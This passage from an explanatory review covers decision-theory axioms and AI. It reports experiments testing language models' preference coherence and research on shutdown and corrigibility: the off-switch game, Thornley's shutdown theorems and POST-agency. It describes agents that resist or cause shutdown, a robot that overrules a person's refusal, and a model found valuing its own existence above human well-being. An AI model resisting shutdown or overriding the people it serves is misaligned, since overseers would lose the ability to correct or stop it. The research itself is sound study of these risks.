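In practice, much existing training already works this way. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless. A rater who would privately enjoy a rude answer is still supposed to mark the polite one as better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore regard the ratings as evidence about a norm, although developers describe them as preferences. Taking that view seriously would change several things about training:

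| | Matching preferences | Matching the norms of a role |
|---|---|---|
| Question for raters | Which answer do you prefer? | Which answer better meets the standard for this role? |
| Whose judgement counts | Every rater's, equally | Sometimes more weight, or a veto, for the people most at risk |
| The user's wishes | The target of training | Information the assistant uses within the norms |
| Options the user can't compare | Recommend the one with the higher score | Explain both and leave the choice to her |

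Suppose eight of ten raters enjoy a joke about a minority, and the other two, who belong to that minority, find it demeaning. Developers who count all ten ratings equally will train the model to tell the joke, while developers who ask whether the joke is harmful and give more weight to the people it is about will train the model not to tell it.

The rewards would also have to be specific to each task. Suppose an assistant earns 9 points for helping with arithmetic and 4 for helping with an essay. If it maximizes its total, it has an incentive to steer students towards arithmetic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give it complete preferences within each task but preferential gaps between different sequences of tasks, so that it does each task well without trying to influence which tasks it gets. They admit that nobody knows how to do this at scale.

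Some of the old difficulties remain under this proposal. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that preference data reflect only the time when they were collected, and the same would be true of ratings based on norms. Negotiated norms can also be bad, so *Position* (2026) calls for a non-negotiable minimum standard and accepts that it would rule out many of people's actual preferences.

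Developers could write the norms down, as some already do in training documents, but Edelman and colleagues doubt that text is enough. An assistant told to "be helpful" might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. They want developers to record how values such as helpfulness, learning and integrity are connected. In one method they favour, a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what the chatbot should pay attention to. People who would give her opposite advice may still give overlapping answers. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this line of work is still mostly theoretical.

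### What should not have a price

The critics' complaint about weighing values against one another also applies to politics. Ngo (2026), in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, argues that economists too readily treat everything as commensurable, or measurable on one scale, such as money. By autonomy he roughly means the ability of people and groups to survive and pursue their plans even when others act against them. This depends on reliable institutions, and people can't rely on an official whose integrity can be bought.

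One of his cases is prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Economists like them because anyone who knows something can profit by betting on it, which makes the information public. But they could also be used to pay bribes. Suppose lobbyists want a minister to announce a policy in April. They offer shares in each date at 3 cents. A share pays $1 if the announcement comes on that date, and buyers get their money back if it never comes. Without ever speaking to the lobbyists, the minister anonymously buys 100,000 shares in 14 April for $3,000, makes the announcement that day and collects $100,000.

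Economists can describe this case. The minister is an agent, the public is her principal, and the market lets a third party pay her. Economists also study how repeated dealings make promises and threats credible, and the 2024 Nobel prize in economics went to research on how institutions form and affect prosperity. So Ngo's case is better evidence against using economics narrowly, by counting the information a market produces and ignoring how the market affects the officials it concerns. His point about prices is stronger. Markets need honest courts and officials, and if courts and officials can be bought, nobody can rely on the contracts and property rights behind every other price.

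Ngo extends the criticism to forecasts about advanced AI, including the idea of measuring its progress by economic growth. He concedes that people who think like economists correctly predicted that AI would spread through society and attract unprecedented investment. He suggests that economic reasoning may work well while institutions are stable and less well over longer periods, especially once AI systems can hold political power.

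### Is advanced AI labour or capital?

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that an economics education can make people worse at thinking about advanced AI. He meant future systems that could do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, carrying out research and learning new skills. Economists divide the inputs to production into labour, which people supply, and capital, such as machines and buildings. Because these AI systems aren't human, economists tend to class them as capital and think of them as they would a moulding machine. Unlike a moulding machine, though, such a system could look for a better job or start a rival firm.

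Wages need not fall in the long run when the number of workers grows, because the newcomers find new things to do, and the cost of each unit usually falls when a factory makes more of a product. Byrnes expects both to be true of advanced AI. Suppose an AI worker earns $50 an hour and costs $40 an hour to run, and every doubling in the number of AI workers cuts the cost by a fifth. After one doubling, the cost is $32, so the hourly profit has risen from $10 to $18 and investors have more reason to double the number again. Byrnes concludes that the market would never settle at a stable price.

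That goes too far if it means that supply and demand could not balance at any given moment, since economists routinely model growing markets that balance. Shortages of chips or electricity could also slow the process. But his main point still holds, that someone who expects AI to behave like ordinary machinery will not think to look for this kind of growth.

Byrnes worries most about what courses on trade leave out. Students learn that trading is better than living in isolation, but for someone with enough power, killing people and taking their property may be better still. Someone who has studied colonial history will ask what a more capable newcomer wants and who could stop it. Byrnes thinks economists often don't ask, because they have already classified the newcomer as equipment.

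His evidence that economics teaching is to blame comes mostly from his conversations and reading, and plenty of people who never studied economics also dismiss the idea of such systems. Some economists take the idea seriously. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and finds that growth in computing power then drives economic growth. This shows that economists can imagine such a technology, but it doesn't address the worry about force because the model is about growth and wages.

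### The reply, and what it costs

Economists can reply to most of these critics that, on the revealed preference view, "preference" is only shorthand for consistent choice. If people care about norms or context, an economist can include these in the description of the outcomes. Edelman and colleagues grant that utility functions can represent concern for others, social roles and rules that people follow.

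The economist Amartya Sen discussed the example of a polite guest who likes cake but never takes the largest slice. She takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when there is also a large one. She seems to contradict herself, since she chose small over medium and then medium over small. The contradiction disappears if "a medium slice" and "a medium slice that is the largest on the plate" count as different outcomes.

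The richer description has a cost, which we can count. Three slices make four possible plates with at least two slices on them, and there are 24 ways to choose one slice from each plate. If we leave out ties, the number of these patterns that fit some consistent ranking depends on how we describe the outcomes:

| What the description includes | Distinct outcomes | Patterns that fit, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
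| The size of the slice | 3 | 6 |
| Its size, and whether it is the largest on the plate | 4 | 10 |
| Its size, and everything else on the plate | 9 | 24 |

The theory rules out 18 patterns under the first description, including the polite guest's. Under the second, it allows for her manners and still rules out 14. Under the third, it rules out none, because no outcome appears on more than one plate, so we can't infer anything from her choice on one plate about her choice on the next. Shah's twitching robot is the extreme case of a description that rules out nothing.

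The second description shows that economists can include a norm and still make predictions. But to write it, they already have to know about table manners, which they can't learn from the axioms. Edelman and colleagues see the same pattern in attempts to correct preferences for addiction or missing information. Someone has to decide which influences count as distortions, and that decision comes from outside the theory. In a draft statement, Edelman and Zhi Xuan consider both adding norms and values to utility functions and rebuilding the theory around them. The cake example suggests that adding them to utility functions can work when people know which norm matters.

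The reply also creates a problem for the third preferentist claim. If a preference is only a consistent pattern of choice, the smoker prefers to smoke, but it doesn't follow that more cigarettes would make him better off. Anyone who thinks AI systems should satisfy people's preferences must mean something more by the word, such as what people would want on reflection, and must then explain which choices reveal it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are useful evidence about people's values but should not themselves be the target. An economist could accept that and still use the same mathematics to describe what people choose.

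## Do the choices of current AI models satisfy the axioms?

Economists can also use this mathematics to describe what AI models choose, if the choices are consistent enough. Researchers have tested this consistency by giving models budgets to spend, gambles to compare and pairs of outcomes to choose between. The models' answers are usually much more consistent than random ones. But none of the studies below found a fully consistent model, and small changes in how researchers ask the questions can change the result.

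### Spending a budget

One kind of test uses purchases. Researchers give a model some money and a list of prices, record what it buys, then change the prices and ask again. Let p · x be the cost of a bundle of goods x at prices p. If the model buys x₁ when it could have afforded x₂, it reveals a preference for x₁ over x₂, and several such preferences can form a chain. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that

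if the model has revealed a preference for x₁ over x₂, directly or through a chain, then p₂ · x₁ ≥ p₂ · x₂,

where p₂ stands for the prices at which it bought x₂. In other words, x₁ must not have been the cheaper bundle when the model bought x₂. Afriat's theorem, in its exact form, says that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function, on which more is better, makes every purchase the best the model could afford.

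Suppose the goods are apples and pears, and a model has 10 to spend each day.

| Prices (apple, pear) | What the model buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (0, 5) | 10 | 5 |
| (2, 1) | (5, 0) | 10 | 5 |

The model buys each fruit when it is expensive. Like the shopper with her coffee and tea, it has revealed a preference for each bundle over the other, so no such utility function exists.

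Afriat's efficiency index measures how bad a violation is. We count a bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the model spent, and the index is the largest e at which the conflict disappears. At 0.6, the reduced budget is 6 and the other bundle still costs less than that, so the conflict remains. At 0.5, the reduced budget is 5 and the other bundle is no longer strictly cheaper, so the conflict disappears. The index is therefore 0.5, on a scale where 1 means full consistency.

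Another measure is how much a trader could earn from the model. If the prices keep alternating, a trader can buy each bundle for 5 when it is cheap and sell it to the model for 10 when it is expensive. The trader's profit is 10, or 50% of the 20 the model spends. Longer records can contain several conflicts. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives an example in which a shopper makes three purchases, costing 11, 9 and 15, that contain three conflicts. These are worth 25%, 12.5% and 20% of the spending involved, an average of about 19%.

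The two measures can give different results. Suppose a model buys five apples and five pears on a day when both cost 1, then eight apples and two pears on a day when apples cost 2 and pears cost 1. The second bundle would have cost 10 on the first day, the same as the first. The first bundle would have cost 15 on the second day, when the model spent 18. These choices violate GARP, but even a tiny budget cut would put the second bundle out of reach on the first day, so the efficiency index is 1. A trader could still make 3 from the model. Andrews suggests choosing prices at random, which makes exact ties almost impossible.

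In 2023 Chen and colleagues gave such tests to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT. Its choices involved risk, payments at different times, sharing with others, and food. According to Andrews, its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, better than people score in comparable experiments. But each test had only two goods and fairly few budgets, which makes it easier to pass. With the two budgets in the table above, a model that picked a random point on each budget line would violate GARP only one time in nine. Andrews accepts that the tests were demanding enough for their purpose, but expects more violations in richer ones. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert, made its purchases much less consistent.

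### Choosing between outcomes

Most things people worry about AI systems wanting have no price. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, therefore asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the formula

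P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

came as close as possible to the recorded choices. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x is better by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better, and these models were also more decisive. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a circle. Random answers would produce circles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

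A utility function that fits a fixed list of outcomes may fail when the outcomes change slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. They had models choose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers A to B and prefers an improved version of A to A, it should prefer the improved version to B. So as a version gets better, the model should never choose it less often. Across 16 model configurations, this held on average in only 59.5% of cases.

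| Model | Consistent cases, reasoning off | Consistent cases, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. Reasoning before answering improved scores in five of the six pairs. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so confusion about which versions were better does not explain the low scores.

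The score can be too strict or too lenient. A single small dip in how often a model chooses an outcome counts as a failure, even if the model otherwise chooses it more often as the outcome improves, as usually happened. A model that always rejects an outcome, however much the researchers improve it, gets full marks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices also changed least on average as outcomes improved, so its score may partly reflect that insensitivity.

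### Noise, several rankings, or none

Mazeika and colleagues' method treats the remaining inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that it is noise. They asked seven models to compare jokes, victims in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items of each kind. If the noise is the same for every item, a model that usually picks i over j and j over k should satisfy

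P(i over k) ≥ the larger of P(i over j) and P(j over k).

GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. It should then have chosen to sacrifice the athlete rather than the old woman at least as reliably, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman. In nearly every combination of model and subject, such violations were larger than noise could explain, and they remained when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

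Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each of them consistent, like a company board whose members each have a consistent ranking but whose majority votes form a cycle. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one. But the number of rankings varied without an obvious pattern. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes. Qwen 2.5 14B needed more than four for half-lives. Only one ranking of half-lives is correct, so the extra rankings can't always represent competing values.

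The most direct test of whether models rank moral values gives the mixture idea less support. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as physically harming someone or betraying a group. The questions covered seven moral principles at six levels of severity, with the options in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each answer instead of asking repeatedly.

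In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely answers fitted a single ranking. That is far better than chance, since seven principles make 21 pairs and coin tosses would fit a ranking only about once in 400 sets. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, it moved physical harm from Grok's worst wrong to its second least bad.

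When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of the four, that ranking did not match any of the individual sets. A made-up example shows how averaging can do this:

| How often the model picks | Options in first order | Options reversed | Average |
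|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

The first column is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The second is the same cycle in reverse. Their average ranks A first, then B, then C, an order the model never followed. Mazeika and colleagues also average over the order of the options, which may partly explain their low rate of cycles. Their result suggests that larger models' average choices are more consistent, but this doesn't guarantee consistency in any one conversation.

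Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off, however, so their results describe a model's immediate answer. With reasoning on, the same models might do better.

### What would test completeness

None of these experiments shows whether a model's preferences are complete. A forced choice produces an answer even where the model has a preferential gap. Swapping the options only tests whether the answer depends on their order. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an even split between two options could mean that the model is indifferent, has a gap, or always picks whichever option comes first.

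The small-improvement test can distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. Researchers would find two outcomes, A and B, that a model picks about equally often, whichever is presented first. They would then make a slightly better version of each, A+ and B+, and check how the model's choices change. The table shows the results we might expect, along with what Mazeika and colleagues' formula gives if the variance of B is very large.

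| How often the model picks | Indifferent | Gap | Very large variance for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A+ over A | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| A+ over B | 98% | about 50% | 52% |
| B+ over B | 98% | 98% | 52% |

The last column shows why researchers need to improve both outcomes. If they improve only A, a formula that gives every outcome a single average utility can still account for the gap by treating it as noise in B. The same column violates Chawla and colleagues' inequality, because their test assumes equal noise. So their results don't strictly rule out Mazeika and colleagues' formula, which allows each outcome its own variance.

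Ajayi and colleagues come closest to running this test, because they improve one option in steps. But they were looking for reversals, and for most pairs their models picked the same option nearly every time. That leaves few evenly split pairs from which to start the test.

A model that is allowed to answer "can't decide" may still give a definite answer out of habit, so researchers should infer gaps in its preferences from its choices and not rely on it to report them. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned someone's preferences and then had to say which of two bundles that person would prefer. In one version of the test, both models correctly answered every question that had an answer, but when the preferences did not settle the matter, they almost never said so. The experiment was about somebody else's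 preferences, so it is only indirect evidence of how models report their own.

### Gambles

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, including the two that apply only to gambles (continuity and independence), and found many violations. Across different families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once.

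Tak and colleagues then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. It took a gamble almost exactly when the average payout was higher than the sure amount. So it would turn down a 10% chance of $100 for a sure $11 but not for a sure $9. When the researchers prompted it to act as if it felt fear, it almost never gambled. Emotional prompts lowered its score on the axioms only slightly, which makes sense, because an agent can be very cautious and still consistent.

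The model departed from Savage's theory when probabilities were unknown. It tended to prefer a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. Suppose a bag contains only red and black balls, in unknown proportions, and someone would rather bet on a fair coin toss than on either colour. She is treating each colour as less than 50% likely, although one of them must be drawn. Many people also choose this way, and some theorists consider it reasonable caution.

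Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and one with 12% and 20%. Each model had to answer with a single letter. Before answering, a language model gives each possible answer a score u, and the probability of answer i is proportional to exp(u(i)/τ), where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. This is the Boltzmann formula that researchers use for people's choices, with 1/τ in place of β. Researchers can read these scores directly in models that anyone can download, whereas economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices.

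The models passed, or nearly passed, the tests of transitivity and continuity, and they consistently avoided investments with both a lower return and a higher risk. They did worse when the researchers changed things that should not matter. An investment's score could change when it was moved to a different place on the list, or when the researchers added a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others. At a temperature of 1, a model picks an investment 95% of the time if its score is ahead by 3, and still picks it 88% of the time if the lead falls to 2. But if the lead is only 0.2, a small shift can reverse the choice. Buchanan and Foster also tested what they call completeness, but their test measures only how likely a model is to answer with a letter on the list, so it doesn't show whether the model has gaps in its preferences.

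All 12 models were risk-averse, to degrees that varied between companies. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, chose based only on the average payout once it could reason. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the contrast holds up, a model's attitude to risk may depend on whether it works through the numbers first.

Models can also contradict themselves when asked for the same preference in two ways. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, which its author calls a work in progress, repeats a 1970s psychology experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The models saw 28 pairs of gambles. Each pair had one gamble with a likely small prize and one with an unlikely large prize. In separate sessions, the models chose between the two gambles and set a selling price for each.

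The models' choices disagreed with their prices 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. At the lowest settings, the models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of cases, and did the opposite in only 9.5%. People in the original experiments made the same mistake. The imbalance suggests that the disagreements were not just noise, although unrelated answers would also disagree about half the time.

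A trader could exploit this. Suppose a model owns the riskier gamble and would not sell it for less than $9, but would sell the safer one for $7. The trader offers to swap the safer gamble for the riskier one, and the model accepts because it chooses the safer gamble when it compares them directly. The trader then buys the safer gamble back for $7, which leaves the model with $2 less than the value it put on its original gamble.

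### Betting against a model

A trader can exploit a model's stated probabilities as well as its preferences. Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showed in 2025 that language models are open to both Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss) and money pumps. They also proposed correcting a model's answers afterwards to prevent this exploitation.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much a trader could win from 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They asked 14 such questions per stock, each in a separate session. In one case, the answers included these:

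| Range of the return, in standard deviations | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 40.00% |
| 0 to 1 | 38.33% |
| −1 to 1 | 81.67% |

The probabilities for the two narrow ranges should add up to the probability for the wide range, but they total 78.33%, not 81.67%. Suppose a ticket on each range pays $1 if the return falls in it, and the model will trade tickets at its stated probabilities. A trader buys tickets on both narrow ranges for a total of 78.33 cents and sells the model a ticket on the wide range for 81.67 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the trader collects $1 and pays $1. Otherwise, nobody pays anything. The trader keeps about 3.3 cents either way, or 1.1 cents per $1 ticket.

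The profits are hypothetical, since nobody traded with the models, and serve as a measure of incoherence. The best set of bets would have earned an average of 0.2 cents per dollar from GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and almost 20 cents from Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. The models differed much less in accuracy, but the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

In further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, incoherence rose when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning, and rose much more when they said their gut feeling was about 70%. Naming the company and adding a news headline also raised it, although these gave the model more information. 95% of the answers were the same all five times, so randomness was not the main cause. But when the researchers put all 14 questions in one message, the incoherence almost vanished, so the model could evidently make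 its answers agree when it gave them together.

Coherent probabilities still don't guarantee coherent decisions. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues that found that the probabilities models state don't fully explain the choices they then make.

### Training models towards the axioms

Developers usually need human judgments or known facts to determine which answers are good. Andrews points out that they can check for consistency without either, and proposes using such checks in training. Developers would generate many artificial choices, record what a model does, calculate a penalty based on how far its answers are from fitting any objective, and train it to reduce that penalty. For probabilities, the penalty is the trader's guaranteed profit. For purchases, it is 1 minus the efficiency index, so the model that bought the wrong fruit each day would get a penalty of 0.5. A third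 penalty, for investments with uncertain returns, is based on whether a single set of probabilities and a single utility function could explain all the model's choices.

The underlying theorems are "if and only if" results, so a model with no penalty has passed every test of that kind of rationality that its answers allow. A second model could look for new problems that the first one fails. Developers could also describe the same problem in different words and penalise the model if its choice changed. Andrews would ask for consistency only within a given role, because it's unclear that a model playing a cautious pensioner should invest like one playing a gambler.

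A penalty for incoherence doesn't determine which objective a model adopts. Suppose the apples in the first example are instead medicine that a user needs, and the pears are advertisements for the company that made the model. The model could remove its penalty by spending the whole budget on medicine every day, or by spending it all on advertisements. Andrews and Sarkar give a similar example for probabilities, in which a forecaster is perfectly coherent but certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A model under pressure to be consistent might even drift towards crude rules like these, because they are easy to apply consistently.

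Andrews therefore wants developers to use the penalties alongside other training, and warns that coherent goals may still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues report some goals that seem bad, including cases where a model valued its own existence above human well-being. Making such a model more consistent without changing its values could make it more dangerous.

Buchanan and Foster show that developers can also train a model to have a particular objective. They trained a model to match target levels of risk aversion, and its later choices came very close to those targets. The method works when someone can write the preference as a formula, so it is less useful for the many things people care about but can't specify.

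### Signs of the predicted pressure

According to the coherence argument, AI systems should become more coherent as they become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues found this trend with model size, but Ajayi and colleagues did not. In Andrews and Sarkar's comparison, the most coherent forecaster was GPT-OSS-120B, a model from August 2025, ahead of the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that a more capable model need not be more coherent, but they tested only one kind of forecast, so it doesn't show that newer models are less coherent in general.

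Reasoning has a clearer effect. It raised compliance with the axioms in Tak and colleagues' tests, brought choices and prices closer together, and helped most of Ajayi and colleagues' models. This partly supports the prediction, since reasoning also makes models more capable. But a model that works out the average payout of every gamble will be consistent because of the arithmetic, so we can't conclude that it cares about the payouts or would act to protect them.

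The result closest to what Omohundro predicted comes from a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, which Andrews summarises. They rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, and it became harder to exploit with bets, although nobody had rewarded it for consistency. Pressure to succeed at a task therefore reduced incoherence, but it did so in the model's beliefs, which training could move towards a right answer that preferences about religion or freedom don't have.

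Most of the failures are also weak evidence against the prediction. A model that answers a survey loses nothing by being inconsistent, and when each question comes in a separate session, it can't compare its answers. An agent that manages money for months and keeps records can lose money by being inconsistent, and it can check its past choices. The experiment with all 14 questions in one message suggests that being able to compare answers makes a difference. Researchers could test the prediction more directly by training agents on tasks where inconsistent choices reduce their reward, and checking whether their choices also become more consistent elsewhere.

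The training text may also explain the successes. Ajayi and colleagues found that models with reasoning switched on were consistent in 89% of cases about saving lives and species, but in only 39% of cases about personal freedom. They suggest that models are more consistent where the people who wrote their training text mostly agree. If so, some of the measured coherence comes from the text, and models could have acquired it without anyone ever exploiting them.

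## Can an agent that departs from the axioms be both useful and willing to be shut down?

Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because it expects to win more games if it keeps running. Researchers have tried to remove that motive either by making an expected-utility maximizer unsure what people want or by dropping one of the axioms, completeness or continuity.

### A robot that asks first

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, takes the first approach. A robot aims to do what is best for a person but isn't certain what that is. It can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either approve it or switch the robot off.

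Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −8.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who always knows | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs 20% of the time | 8 | −1.6 | 4.16 |

Deferring is best here because the person stops the plan mostly when it is bad. If she approves exactly those plans that are good for her, the robot never loses by deferring, and it gains whenever it is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. If she errs with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 9.2e. Once she errs more than about 35% of the time, this is less than the 2.8 the robot expects from acting without asking.

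The robot's uncertainty is essential, as it was for the assistant in Benavoli and colleagues' model. If the robot stores only a single estimate, that the plan is worth 2.8, it expects to learn nothing from her. Deferring is then worth only 2.66 if she errs 5% of the time.

### Why the robot might not ask

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why such a robot might not defer. First, it might not value learning. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an agent worse off on average, but the proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its probabilities correctly. Correct revision takes so much computation that real systems can only approximate it, and a sensible system would take this limitation into account.

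An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, and so violates independence, may refuse free information because it might be misleading. An agent without precise probabilities may also refuse it. Designers who drop an axiom to make an agent more cautious could therefore remove its reason to ask for information.

Neth's second reason applies even if the robot values learning. For example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel that it thinks could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right, because it avoids a 10% chance of booking a hotel she would dislike, with an average loss of 5. But people misspeak, lie and deceive themselves. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking.

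The assistant in this example would still be willing to hear her answer. With an error rate of 2%, though, it would book the hotel even if she said no, because it would treat the refusal as a mistake. Deferring means giving up the option to book anyway, so an agent can value information without being willing to defer.

Neth agrees that a robot with good evidence that someone is mistaken should overrule her, as long as the robot's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want, and specifying the right starting beliefs about what they want is presumably just as hard. A robot with strange beliefs might carry out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, confident that people would approve.

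*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the robot and the person each know something the other doesn't, giving either of them more information can make the robot defer more or less. The original game still describes a real incentive to ask, which is strongest when the robot is very unsure and the person is usually right. A capable system that is confident and wrong, the case people fear most, has the least incentive to ask.

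### When an agent will fight the button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He doesn't assume that the agent wants what is good for people.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can lower the chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Thornley makes six assumptions about it:

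1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead, by predicting what it would do after each action.
3. It doesn't care whether it has tried to interfere with the button, as long as everything else is the same.
4. If it is indifferent between two prizes in a gamble, it doesn't mind if probability moves from one to the other.
5. Its preferences are transitive.
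6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X in a gamble between the two.

The third and fourth assumptions imply that the agent values what follows a press equally, whatever it did to the button. The same is true of what follows if nobody presses it. The agent's three actions therefore differ only in the chance of a press. If it prefers what follows when nobody presses, the sixth assumption implies that it prefers a 90% chance of that to a 50% chance, so it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers what follows a press, it will reliably try to cause one.

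This theorem needs neither completeness nor continuity, but Thornley uses completeness to work out how often a useful agent will have a preference about the button. For example, an agent might run for a short or a long time, discover between 0 and 5 facts in either case, and prefer more facts to fewer for a given running time. If its preferences are complete and it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with 3 facts to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run are ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30.

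A third theorem concerns how much the agent will give up to control its shutdown button. A useful agent should be patient enough to give up 50 facts today for 101 tomorrow. Suppose also that it doesn't mind whether someone shuts it down before or after a day on which it discovers nothing. It will then give up today's 50 facts to stop someone from shutting it down tomorrow. A more patient agent is usually more useful, but it will also give up more to control the button.

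### Gaps between runs of different lengths

Thornley's remedy, proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up completeness by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finder would still prefer 5 facts to 4 if both runs were short or both were long. But it would have a preferential gap between every short run and every long one, however many facts either contained. No improvement closes these gaps. Petersen's guarantee covers gaps of this kind, and his results suggest that they need not lead to dominated strategies.

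Such an agent has no preference between a run that ends when someone presses the button and a longer one, so the first theorem gives it no motive to interfere. In practice, though, it will rarely know how long it is going to run, and it has to choose between gambles. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, it will choose gamble X over gamble Y whenever both leave the same lengths possible and

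Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the run turns out to have length l, and the sum covers all the possible lengths. The formula is expected utility with the probabilities of the lengths removed. Thornley calls the condition Neutrality+.

| Action | Utility if the run is short | Utility if the run is long | Chance of a short run | Expected utility | Sum used by the neutral agent |
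|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 10 | 50% | 7 | 14 |
| Block the button | 3 | 9 | 10% | 8.4 | 12 |

Blocking the button takes effort, which lowers the agent's payoff by 1 however long it runs. An ordinary maximiser accepts that loss for a better chance of a long run. The neutral agent ignores the change in the chances and counts only the loss, so it leaves the button alone. It behaves like someone who is certain that she can't affect when she will die, and who might still save for her old age but wouldn't buy a smoke alarm.

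The remedy therefore works only if blocking shutdown hinders the agent's work. If blocking had no effect on that work, the two sums would be equal and the agent would have no reason to prefer either option. If blocking helped with the work, say by giving the agent more computers, the agent would have a reason to block.

### Training agents to be neutral

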